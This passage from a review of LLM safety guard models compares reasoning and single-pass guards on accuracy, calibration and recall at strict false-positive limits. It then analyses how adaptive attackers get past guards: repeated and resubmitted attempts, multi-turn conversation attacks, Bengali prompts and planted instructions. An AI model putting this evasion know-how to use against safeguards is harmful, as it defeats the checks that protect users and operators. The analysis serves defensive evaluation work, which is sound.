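On Llama, the rationales made no measurable difference. The standard deviation of scores between runs was at most 0.4. At that upper limit, three runs of each version could miss a real effect of about 0.9 points in either direction, so the experiment rules out a large benefit on these tests but not a small one.

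Na's result also supports the suspicion that GuardReasoner's developers used a weak label-only baseline. Their version of the same small Llama model scored 81.01 with rationales, close to Na's 81.35. Their label-only version scored 74.71, almost 7 points below Na's. So most of the benefit they reported from rationales at this size probably came from the weak baseline.

The T5 result looks much worse for reasoning, but Na treats it only as supporting evidence. During training, the model predicts each word of a rationale from the correct earlier words, but in use it has to continue from its own, so one mistake can lead to others. A 220-million-parameter model may write rationales too poor to help.

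LeanGuard scored 82.90, slightly higher than the 82.05 that Na measured for the released GuardReasoner-1B and the 82.50 that GuardReasoner's developers reported for the 3-billion version. ModernBERT had newer pretraining than the Llama models, so Na claims only that a small encoder is sufficient for these benchmarks. The paper's conclusion says that reasoning brings no measurable gain "at both 1.24B and 3B", but the reported evidence at 3 billion parameters compares GuardReasoner with the encoder, not with a label-only version of the same Llama model.

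Na also tested how wrong training labels affect LeanGuard. Corrupting 30% of them lowered its F1 from 83.04 to 80.56 in one run. The paper presents this as evidence against the belief that reasoning guards are more robust to label errors, but the only other model in the test is a label-only T5, so we don't know whether a reasoning guard trained on the same corrupted labels would have lost less or more.

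### Whether the guard decides before it writes

Na suggests that the rationale makes no difference to the verdict, because the guard's verdict is already fixed when it generates the rationale to justify it. Two pieces of evidence support this.

The first comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. Na trained the probe to recognise harmful inputs from the state just before the verdict, then applied it to states near the beginning and middle of the rationale. The probe's confidence that an input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the beginning and at the verdict. If the guard were computing its verdict as it generated the rationale, this confidence should rise along the way.

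However, the average confidence could stay constant while many verdicts changed, if increases on some inputs offset decreases on others. It would be more informative to know how often the probe's early verdict matches the final one on the same input, and how often each is right.

Second, Na had the guard write new rationales for the same inputs and took a majority vote. The verdict changed on 5.08% of inputs. The exact wording of a rationale therefore rarely affects the verdict, but this doesn't show that the guard would have reached the same verdict without one, since a guard that needs to reason could still reach the same verdict each time. A more direct test would ask the guard for its verdict before it writes anything, or insert a rationale that argues for the opposite verdict.

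Na generalizes from the measurement, claiming that if the final verdict matches the first impression with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the rationale corrects a mistaken first impression with probability at most $\epsilon$. This bound holds for the share of all inputs corrected, but the share of mistakes corrected can be much larger. If 15% of first impressions are wrong and rationales change 5% of verdicts, always for the better, they fix a third of the mistakes. The paper also states that the final error rate is at least $(1-\epsilon)$ times the initial one, or 14.25% in this example, but its assumptions guarantee only that it is at least the initial rate minus $\epsilon$, or 10%.

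The accuracy comparison is therefore stronger evidence than either test of the rationales. If rationales had fixed a third of the mistakes, the reasoning version of Llama should have scored higher than the label-only version.

### Information and computation

There is also a theoretical argument that a rationale can't help. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ its correct label and $R$ the rationale. The guard produces $R$ from $X$ and some random sampling that has nothing to do with the label, so

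$$I(Y; R \mid X) = 0$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much $R$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ once $X$ is known. It is zero because $R$ depends on the label $Y$ only through $X$.

Na calls this argument real but weak, because a rationale can still make the label easier to compute. The numbers 47 and 83 determine their product, 3,901, but most people need to write down the partial products, 3,760 and 141, to calculate it. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. A guard that answers immediately must reach its verdict within that limit, whereas a reasoning guard can build on intermediate results.

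The argument also applies only when the guard is in use. If a guard benefits mainly from facts it learned during training from GPT-4o's rationales, it might keep that benefit even if it stops writing its own.

Na found that a single score from LeanGuard's internal representation ranks a harmful text above a harmless one 92.6% of the time. One pass is evidently enough for most of these texts, without the extra computation of reasoning. The other 7.4% of pairs could include texts that need several steps of reasoning, mislabeled texts, or both.

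*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) separates computation from written text by training a guard, CoLaGuard, to reason without writing out its steps. CoLaGuard first learns to write GuardReasoner's rationales. Training then replaces the written steps one at a time with latent steps, in which the model feeds its internal state back into itself instead of producing text. The finished 8-billion-parameter guard takes six latent steps before giving its verdict. Its F1 on harmful prompts and responses is 83.78, compared with 83.77 for a GuardReasoner of the same size.

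With no latent steps, the same CoLaGuard weights scored 80.92, and the score rose with each increase in the number of steps. This is some evidence that additional computation helps even without written reasoning. But CoLaGuard had learned to answer after six steps, so the score without them could be lower just because that setting was unfamiliar. The right comparison would be a label-only version of the same Llama model, which Sai and colleagues don't report.

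They also found that, on one H100 processor, GuardReasoner-8B took 4,408 milliseconds per query, CoLaGuard took 342, and Llama Guard 3, a single-pass guard of the same size, took 111. The fortyfold difference between GuardReasoner-8B and Llama Guard 3 is more reliable than Na's estimate that LeanGuard uses about a hundredth of a reasoning guard's compute. Na's formula assumes that the reasoning guard reprocesses the whole input for every token it writes, but language models normally store those results and reuse them. With that reuse, a 1.24-billion-parameter guard given a 300-token input and writing a 260-token rationale would do about 6 times as much arithmetic as LeanGuard. It would still be slow, because it writes one token at a time.

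### Larger models and a different training loss

The largest model in Na's controlled comparison has 1.24 billion parameters, and larger models may write more useful rationales. The reasoning versions learned by imitation, so the result is weak evidence about guards like RSafe, which learn from rewards for correct verdicts. The benchmarks are mostly short and familiar, and several come from the same datasets as the training examples. None of them tests the guard on a new policy, which is where Sreedhar and colleagues found their clearest gain from reasoning, 3.3 points on Llama. Na acknowledges most of these limits and expects reasoning to help with rules that have several parts or require looking something up.

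Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) come closest to an independent check in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. Using Llama-3.1-8B, they trained guards separately on three datasets and tested each guard on all three, for nine combinations. The base model wrote its own rationales from the prompt alone, without the label, so a larger teacher's knowledge couldn't explain any gain.

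They tried plain step-by-step reasoning and a "dual" form in which the guard argues that the prompt is safe, argues that it is unsafe, and then weighs the two arguments. They also tried two training losses. The ordinary loss averages over every token, so the rationale dominates it, as in GuardReasoner's training. The reweighted loss averages separately over the rationale, the label and the other parts of the output, then adds the averages with chosen weights. These are the mean F1 scores over the nine combinations:

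| Reasoning | Ordinary loss | Reweighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | not reported |
| Plain | 69.7 | 78.9 |
| Dual | 73.4 | 79.9 |

With the ordinary loss, plain reasoning lowered the score in all nine combinations, and dual reasoning lowered it in eight. With the reweighted loss, dual reasoning beat the label-only guard in eight. The best reasoning guard is about 1.5 points ahead on average, but some or all of that lead could come from the reweighted loss rather than the reasoning. Reweighting might have helped the label-only guard too, because its output included formatting and quotations from the prompt as well as the label. The table has no result for a label-only guard trained with the reweighted loss, which would settle the matter.

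The result also weakens Na's conclusion a little, because Na trained the reasoning versions with an ordinary loss, and a different loss might have put the reasoning version of Llama ahead. Even then, single-pass guards would be close behind, at least on familiar kinds of prompt.

In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on rationales improves a guard that doesn't write them in use. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at Ant Group, switched reasoning off, and averaged F1 over tests of prompts and responses. The guard scored 0.856 when trained without rationales, 0.828 when every example had one, and 0.840 when a random half did. It scored 0.860 when all borderline cases and half of the rest had rationales. This is only 0.004 higher than training without rationales, and there were no repeated runs to show how much scores vary by chance.

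The guard that dropped to 0.828 had learned to write a rationale first and then wasn't allowed to, so the drop doesn't mean that reasoning is harmful. But the experiment gives little evidence that rationales teach a guard much that labels don't. Later training on difficult examples raised the score to 0.878, although that training also used rationales, and the paper has no label-only version for comparison.

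### Whether guards cite the right evidence

A rationale that doesn't improve the verdict could still help a human reviewer if it identifies what is wrong with the text. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *TRACE* (August 2026). They collected 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, had four models respond to them, and kept the models' reasoning and final answers. Three larger language models then labelled each text as safe or unsafe and quoted the passages that supported the label. The researchers took the majority label, kept only quotations from models that agreed with it, and checked that the quoted words appeared in the text. People handled the cases in which no quotation passed this check.

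Of the 18 guards in the test, only four, from three families, explain their verdicts: Octopus, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of YuFeng-XGuard. The best was the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard:

| Text | F1 of verdicts | Overlap with quoted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 88.27% | 11.68% |
| Models' reasoning | 84.26% | 14.88% |
| Final answers | 86.11% | 13.71% |

The overlap measure is a word-level F1 score, which is high only if the guard's evidence contains most of the quoted words and few others. Wu and colleagues conclude that guards struggle to find the evidence for their own verdicts.

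The figures probably exaggerate the problem. If the measure takes a guard's whole explanation as its evidence, a 100-word explanation that includes all eight words of the correct quotation scores only $2 \times 8 / (100 + 8) = 14.8\%$. The test also requires evidence that safe texts are safe, and 43% of the prompts are safe. A guard that says it found nothing harmful has given a good reason, but its explanation will share few words with any quotation.

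The test also doesn't show what caused a verdict, since a guard could quote the right phrase after deciding on other grounds. The same doubt applies to the explanations from LR-Guard, which Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) describe in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. LR-Guard replaces the written arguments of their earlier reasoning guard with 32 learned tokens that it processes in one pass. It scored higher than the earlier guard in six of nine combinations and ran 19.4 times as fast on single queries. If an operator asks for an explanation, a separate set of weights generates one after the verdict. Training rewards these weights for text that resembles the earlier guard's rationale, so a convincing explanation isn't proof that LR-Guard reached its verdict that way.

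A guard can also learn to quote the offending words without writing a rationale. In the earlier experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Islam and colleagues scored each guard on how well it picked out phrases that annotators had marked unsafe. The guard with dual reasoning and the reweighted loss averaged 70.7 over the nine combinations, and the label-only guard with the ordinary loss averaged 68.9. Those quotations may be enough for an operator who mainly needs to see which words led to a block.

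## What reasoning does to confidence scores and thresholds

A guard's F1 describes its performance at one threshold, usually a score of 0.5. An operator with many harmless users may find that this threshold blocks too many of them and raise it until false alarms are rare. With false alarms held that low, a guard that reasons can have much lower recall than the same guard answering directly, even if reasoning makes it more accurate at 0.5.

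### Reading a score and capping false alarms

A guard's score $s(x)$ for an input $x$ is usually the probability of "unsafe" divided by the combined probability of "unsafe" and "safe". ShieldGemma computes its score the same way from "Yes" and "No". The model computes each probability from a number called a logit. If the logits are 2 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", the score is $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) = 0.88$.

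A reasoning guard outputs its label after a rationale $r$, so its score $s(x, r)$ depends on the rationale as well as the input $x$. If the rationale ends with "this request asks for help with a crime", the label "unsafe" is almost certain to follow, even if that statement is false. The score may therefore reflect how clearly the rationale supports the label rather than how likely the label is to be correct.

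An operator can cap the false-positive rate at 1% by scoring 10,000 requests known to be safe and setting the threshold at the 101st-highest score. The guard then flags only the 100 safe requests that score above it. Its recall at that threshold depends only on the order of the scores.

### Apple's comparison of reasoning on and off

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple, October 2025) examines how reasoning affects recall when false alarms have to be rare. It covers safety classification and hallucination detection (checking whether an answer is faithful to its source documents). The researchers tested five general-purpose Llama and Qwen models, three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1), and models fine-tuned for each task.

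The fine-tuned safety guard was Llama-3-8B, trained on GuardReasoner's data, including the rationales. The researchers tested it on nine datasets from GuardReasoner's evaluation, four of prompts and five of responses. With reasoning on, the guard wrote a rationale, then the researchers appended the start of the verdict line and read the logits of the two labels. With reasoning off, they appended the same text directly after the prompt.

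At a threshold of 0.5, the guard with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. Its recall fell to 13.8% when the researchers capped the false-positive rate at 1%, while the same guard without reasoning still caught 40.0%. These are averages weighted by the size of each test set:

| Measure | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% |
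| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 0.1% | 3.7% | 19.8% |

At 1%, reasoning lowered recall on all nine test sets. The largest drop was on the XSTest responses, where the guard caught 78.2% of unsafe texts without reasoning and none with it. At 5%, reasoning raised recall on two of the nine.

Chegini and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and recall at strict thresholds. But this guard's higher accuracy with reasoning may come mostly from where the threshold is set. On OpenAI Moderation, accuracy was 81.4% with reasoning and 66.6% without, but the chance that a random unsafe text scored higher than a random safe one was 92.1% with reasoning and 95.0% without. The guard ranked the texts better without reasoning, so a higher threshold would probably have closed much of the accuracy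 gap. Its ranking was also better without reasoning on average across all nine sets, at 88.4% compared with 85.5%.

The comparison may even understate what a single-pass guard can do, because the study's only fine-tuned safety guard had apparently learned to write rationales.

Recall at 1% is also very sensitive to wrong labels. The Aegis test set has only 126 safe prompts, so a 1% cap allows one false alarm, and two harmful prompts mislabelled as safe could set the threshold for the whole test. Suppose 2% of a test set's "safe" texts are really unsafe, and a guard scores every truly unsafe text above every truly safe one, with the unsafe texts in random order. Its measured recall at 1% would be only about half, although it made no mistakes. Both modes were tested against the same labels, so label errors cast more doubt on the absolute figures than on the gap between them. The researchers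 also use a separate threshold for each test set, which an operator with mixed traffic couldn't do.

### What the difference costs in a million requests

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and the guard has the same error rates as in the study. At a 1% false-positive rate, the guard would wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 safe requests.

| Guard setting | False alarms | Harmful requests caught |
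|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on, threshold of 0.5 | 152,847 | 769 |
| Reasoning on, 1% cap | 9,990 | 138 |
| Reasoning off, 1% cap | 9,990 | 400 |
| Reasoning on, 0.1% cap | 999 | 37 |
| Reasoning off, 0.1% cap | 999 | 198 |

Under the 1% cap, turning reasoning off catches 262 more harmful requests with the same number of false alarms. About one alarm in 26 is real without reasoning, compared with one in 73 with it. Neither setting is good, since even with reasoning off the safeguard misses 600 harmful requests.

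Both modes might do better on real traffic. Some of the benchmarks include safe texts that resemble harmful ones, whereas most real requests are about things like recipes and homework. An operator who set the threshold on ordinary traffic could probably lower it and catch more harmful content, but the study doesn't show whether the gap between the two modes would shrink.

### Why the scores move to the extremes

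With reasoning on, most of the fine-tuned guard's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9. With reasoning off, more of them were between 0.3 and 0.7, including scores for texts it misclassified. To find out when the change happens, Chegini and colleagues stopped the rationale after each token, appended the start of the verdict line and read the score. In one example, Llama-8B without any guard training put the chance that a safe ToxicChat prompt was unsafe at 9% at the start of the rationale and 99% by the end.

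The researchers found the same rise when they averaged over many false alarms, for several models and both tasks. Part of the rise comes from selecting only false alarms, which are by definition safe texts with final scores above 0.5. The averages therefore can't show how often a rationale lowers a safe text's score.

Another of their results shows that this happens often. Llama-8B without guard training wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts when it answered directly. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and introduced 63 new ones, leaving 453. A rationale can therefore remove more than half of the false alarms and still make a strict threshold harder to set, if the remaining ones have scores near 1. The operator then has to raise the threshold past those scores to get below the cap, which also excludes most of the correctly flagged texts.

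Training on rationales seems to make the problem worse. Before fine-tuning, Llama-8B's recall at 1% was 29.5% with reasoning and 31.8% without, a gap of about 2 points. After fine-tuning on GuardReasoner's data, the gap was 26 points. A likely cause is that the training rationales, written by GPT-4o, nearly always agree with the label, so the training loss rewards the guard for being almost certain of whatever its rationale concludes. In use, the guard is still almost certain when its own rationale is wrong.

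This can't be the whole explanation, because QwQ-32B, which had no guard training in the study, fell from 31.7% to 8.1% when it reasoned. The effect also varies between reasoning models. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), which tested models on scientific questions, found that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reduced this polarisation, while gpt-oss and Magistral reproduced it. The paper suggests that models keep more moderate scores if their training encourages them to consider several options, but it did not test this in a controlled experiment.

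### Overconfidence and lost order

Guards that don't reason can be overconfident too. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested nine guards that don't write rationales. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by 34.9 percentage points on average.

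The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides both logits by a number $T$ chosen on labelled examples. With $T = 2$, the score of 0.88 from the earlier example becomes 0.73. This can make a score a better estimate of the probability that a text is unsafe, but it never changes which of two texts scores higher, so it can't change recall at a given false-positive rate. An overconfident guard can still work well at a strict threshold if it scores unsafe texts at 0.999 and safe ones at 0.99. But the reasoning guard's scores near 1 no longer separate unsafe texts from safe ones.

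### LeanGuard's recall at a strict threshold

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* provides a second test. At a 1% false-positive rate, LeanGuard, the small encoder that roughly matches reasoning guards on F1, caught 44.8% of harmful texts, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na also attributes the gap to polarised scores.

These figures are close to Apple's 40.0% and 13.8%, but they come from a weaker comparison. LeanGuard and the reasoning guard differ in architecture, size and pretraining, any of which could affect how well a guard orders texts. Their scores also come from different sources, LeanGuard's from its classification layer and the reasoning guard's from the probability of a single token. Na also trained a label-only version of the same Llama model for the accuracy experiment, and its recall at 1% would have isolated the effect of reasoning.

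*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), a later paper by the same researcher, extends the test to guards that check images. Na found that 99.8% of a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one, and that the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Rounding could explain some of this, because Na ran the models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the largest value below 1 is about 0.996. If Na also computed the scores in that format, 0.999 and 0.9999 would both become 1, and the operator could recover some of the lost ranking by comparing logits.

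The paper's own guard, ResponseGuard, outputs a score without reasoning. Its confidence differs from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average, or 1.5 after temperature scaling. But a well-calibrated guard can still raise many false alarms. When Na ran ResponseGuard after every sentence of an answer, with a threshold of about 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. Each sentence checked adds another chance of a false alarm, just as each rule in a long policy does, so an operator who screens text as it streams needs a stricter threshold for each check.

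*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports similar evidence from outside safety, in language models that grade text. When the researchers calculated each grade as an average weighted by token probabilities, grading without reasoning was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases.

### Asking for confidence or averaging two scores

An operator could ask the guard to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 instead of using token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B. At a 1% false-positive rate, stated confidence gave an average recall of 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without. Token probabilities from the same prompts gave 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. Recall from stated confidence was zero on four of the nine test sets with reasoning and on five without.

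Stated confidence scores probably fail because models use only a few distinct values. If a guard answers "unsafe, 95" for 2% of safe texts, an operator who wants to flag fewer than 2% of safe texts has to set the threshold above 95. The guard then misses every unsafe text that also scored 95.

The researchers also added a sentence telling models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a certain percentage sure, and tested levels from 60% to 99%. On ToxicChat, a 90% level raised recall at the 1% cap from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B with reasoning, and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Guards without reasoning still did better overall, and an operator would have to find the best level by testing, since it may differ between models and kinds of text.

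Averaging the scores from both modes is the remedy that Chegini and colleagues consider most promising:

$$\bar{s}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, s(x, r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s(x)$$

Suppose two texts both score 0.99 with reasoning, but their direct scores, without reasoning, are 0.8 and 0.4. The averages are 0.895 and 0.695, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. A text that scores near 0 with reasoning can't average much more than 0.5, whatever its direct score. At a strict threshold, a guard that averages the two scores therefore flags a text only if the rationale ends in "unsafe" and the direct score is also high. The rationale removes some false alarms, and the direct score ranks the remaining texts.

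The main evidence for averaging comes from hallucination detection. On CovidQA, a set of questions about medical articles, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of unfaithful answers at the 1% cap on false alarms without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average. Reasoning did well here because the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of faithful answers at its default threshold, so the operator had few false alarms to remove. The fine-tuned safety guard had a false alarm rate of 15.3% at its default threshold.

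For safety, the study reports averaging only for the five general-purpose models, without guard training. This is their recall at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 29.5% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

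Averaging was much better than reasoning alone for most of these models, but it was at most 1.3 points better than the direct score and was worse twice. Someone who mainly wants few false alarms could therefore skip the rationale and get about the same recall. Averaging might help more with a fine-tuned guard, whose two modes differ more, but it would require a rationale for every text, whereas two-stage systems reason about only some of them.

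## Attackers who adapt to the guard

A guard's recall at any threshold is an average over a test set. But an attacker who wants one forbidden answer can look for a single input that keeps its harmful purpose and that the guard labels safe.

Suppose there are a million ways to word a harmful request and a guard misses 100 of them. Its average error on these wordings is 0.01%, but anyone who finds one of the 100 gets past it. To count this as a failure, let $A(x)$ be the set of inputs with the same harmful purpose as the request $x$. The guard's worst-case error is the share of harmful requests for which it misses at least one version:

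$$\varepsilon_{\text{worst}}(h) = \Pr_{x}\,[\,h(x') = \text{safe for some } x' \in A(x)\,]$$

An attacker can send only inputs that the guard gets wrong, so the distribution-shift bound allows for a worst-case error of 100%. The guard reaches that error on a test set containing just one such request.

The target model also has to understand the reworded request and answer it. Wang and colleagues define an attacker's aim as finding the prompt $P$ most likely to produce a response $R$ that meets a harmful goal $G$. With a guard on the input, the attacker's best possible success rate is

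$$\sup_{P}\ \Pr_{R \sim \text{LLM}(P)}\,[\,\text{the guard allows } P \text{ and } R \text{ meets } G\,]$$

where sup means the highest value over all prompts. This can be low even for a guard with many blind spots, if the prompts that fool the guard also confuse the target model. Nobody can measure it exactly, because there are far too many prompts to try. A test that finds a bypass proves that one exists, but a test that finds none may not have searched well enough.

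### What an attacker can see

How quickly an attacker finds a bypass depends partly on what they can see of the guard.

| Access | What the attacker sees | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Internals | The weights and every intermediate calculation | A guard that anyone can download |
| Scores | How unsafe the guard rates each input | A moderation service that returns scores |
| Verdicts | Whether the guard blocked the input | A chatbot that returns a stock refusal |

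An attacker who sees the guard's scores can tell which blocked attempts came close to the threshold, but one who sees only its verdicts cannot. In many chatbots even the verdict is unclear, because a refusal could come from either the guard or the target model.

Showing users a reasoning guard's rationale helps honest users understand why the guard blocked them, but it also reveals to attackers what the guard detected. Wang and colleagues warn that more interpretable guards may enable new attacks.

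Security testers normally assume that the attacker knows the design. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, so long as the key stays secret. Designs leak, and a key is much easier to change than a whole system. A guard has no real equivalent of a key, and the assumption holds for Llama Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard because their developers published the weights. An attacker can run such a guard privately as often as they like without the operator seeing any of the failed attempts.

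Keeping a guard private still slows attackers down. But a test that relies on secrecy will overstate the guard's robustness once someone learns how the guard works.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt gets past the guard with the same independent probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

At a slip rate of 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. The next table gives the number of attempts an attacker needs at lower slip rates.

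| Slip rate per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

Halving the share of attacks that a guard misses roughly doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs. If recall rises from 99% to 99.5%, an attacker then needs only about 70 more attempts for an even chance of success, which a program can easily make.

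Real attempts aren't independent, however, because an attacker can learn from each failure and improve. If the slip rate starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with every attempt, the attacker has an even chance of getting through at least once in 29 attempts, instead of the 69 needed at a constant 1%.

If a guard always gives the same verdict on the same text, an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. A reasoning guard that samples its rationale at random can give different verdicts on the same text, so a blocked text may pass when the attacker sends it again. The operator can prevent this by storing and reusing verdicts or by making the guard always choose its most probable token.

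Some requests are also easier to get past a guard than others. Suppose that 1% of harmful requests always slip through and the other 99% never do. The average slip rate is still 1%, but someone who repeats one request 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, not 63%. In general, when the slip rate $q$ differs between requests, applying $1-(1-q)^n$ to the average rate overestimates the chance of success, because the formula's value rises more and more slowly as $q$ grows.

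This makes published success rates over several attempts hard to extrapolate. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the security company Gray Swan measures how often instructions hidden in a document or web page take over an AI agent within 15 attacks. The rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attacks were independent, each would have about a 0.16% chance of succeeding against Gemini, and the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds would be 14%. But if the 2.3% comes from a few weak scenarios, further attacks on the rest might all fail.

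Account bans limit how many attempts an attacker can make with each account. If each request has a 1% chance of getting past the guard and the operator bans an account after five flagged requests, the attacker has about a 5% chance of success per account and needs 14 accounts for a 50% chance of getting at least one request through. Bans help if accounts are expensive or require proof of identity, but not if the attacker can practise on a downloaded copy of the guard.

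Bans also affect honest users. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and its errors are independent, about 0.34% of people who send 100 harmless requests will be flagged five or more times. A service that bans users at five flags would ban about 3,400 of every million such people.

### Static and adaptive tests

Testing a guard on a fixed set of attacks measures its average error on old attacks. An adaptive test comes closer to measuring its worst-case error, but the result depends on the attacker's skill and budget, so a failure rate is hard to interpret unless the budget is stated. The attackers can be programs or people. Anthropic, for example, used human red-teamers to test its Constitutional Classifiers.

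In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions reported that adaptive attackers got past most of 12 defences over 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to have failure rates near zero.

A low failure rate on a static set of attack prompts is therefore weak evidence that a guard is robust, but a high failure rate is still a good reason to reject it. An adaptive attacker can also use the prompts in the set, so the guard will do no better against that attacker than it did in the test.

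### How types of guard compare

Wang and colleagues tested guards of several types against nine kinds of attack. Six used the same inputs against every guard protecting the same target model. The other three were adaptive and produced different inputs for each guarded system. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the target model's answers from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer scored 5.

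The average over all nine attacks hides a large difference between one adaptive attack, which unfolds over a conversation, and the other eight. These success rates are for guards that check the input to Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Guard | Mean of eight attacks | Adaptive conversation attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 91% |
| Llama Guard | 14.2% | 91% |
| GradientCuff | 8.6% | 64% |
| Prompt Guard | 7.0% | 91% |
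| WildGuard | 4.1% | 96% |
| GuardReasoner | 3.7% | 92% |

GuardReasoner, the only reasoning guard in this table, did best on the eight attacks, but only slightly better than WildGuard, which gives its verdict in one pass. Neither helped against the conversation attack. The rates above 91% probably reflect chance, since that attack used 100 harmful goals and generated new conversations each time. Versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner that check the output failed 95% or 96% of the time.

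GradientCuff examines the target model's internal calculations instead of classifying the text. It seems to be a partial exception at best, because the conversation attack succeeded 93% of the time when the target model was Vicuna-13b, which refuses much less reliably than Llama.

GuardReasoner did hold the other two adaptive attacks, which use a single prompt, to success rates of 3% and 1%. Adapting to the guard therefore doesn't guarantee success, at least with the budgets in this test.

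Wang and colleagues attribute GuardReasoner's results to reasoning before the verdict. Its gap over WildGuard was larger with Vicuna, where the average across eight attacks was 5.8% for GuardReasoner and 9.3% for WildGuard. But that whole gap comes from two sets of prompts, one of disguised requests and one in Bengali. GuardReasoner's base model may handle Bengali better than WildGuard's, and the comparison doesn't include a label-only version of GuardReasoner, which could rule this out.

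#### Cost and false alarms

GradientCuff and the two versions of GuardReasoner added the most delay on harmless prompts, while most other guards added no more than about half a second. GuardReasoner also used the most graphics memory. Checking an output usually takes longer than checking an input, because the guard has to wait for the target model to finish. An input guard can save time on a harmful request by stopping the target model before it starts.

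On 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, the highest false-positive rate was 22.1%, for a version of SelfDefend, which asks a second language model to find harmful passages in the prompt. Wang and colleagues report the other guards' rates mainly as scores relative to the best and worst guard. Those scores imply rates of at least 12% for WildGuard and 10% for GuardReasoner when they check prompts, and 2% for each when they check answers. Access to the answer seems to help a guard classify a suspicious but harmless question correctly.

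Wang and colleagues also combine five measures (attack success, the share of attacks that pass the guard, delay, memory and false alarms) into a single score with equal weights. Prompt Guard, the small encoder, ranked first of 13, and GuardReasoner applied to inputs ranked last. Yet Prompt Guard let through all 315 Bengali prompts, although it blocked all 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. Attackers can choose which kind of prompt to send, so this weakness is more serious than an average over attacks suggests. The combined score is more useful to someone with a small computing budget and few determined attackers.

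A guard built on a language model could obey instructions in the text it checks. Wang and colleagues tried 203 public examples of such instructions on the guards. None made a guard abandon its task, though the guards had only modest success at flagging the examples. This static test doesn't show what would happen if someone wrote instructions for a particular guard.

### NIST's proof about finite guardrails

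In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof first appeared in a preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), and the peer-reviewed version (Vassilev, 2026) came out in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May.

The preprint adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns the shortest program that prints a given text. A short program can print a million copies of the letter A, but printing a million random letters usually takes a program about as long as the text itself.

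For a prompt $x$ and a number $n$, let $T(x)$ be the statement that every program that prints $x$ is longer than $n$ bits. The argument then has four steps:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. $T(x)$ is therefore true for some forbidden prompts.
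2. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of $T(x)$ for one of these prompts. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a pair, and print $x$.
3. The search program consists of a fixed amount of code, $c$ bits, plus the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write. If $c$ is 10,000 and $n$ is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits, far fewer than $n$.
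4. A program shorter than $n$ bits would then print $x$, which contradicts $T(x)$. The checker therefore can't verify $T(x)$ for any forbidden prompt, although it is true for some.

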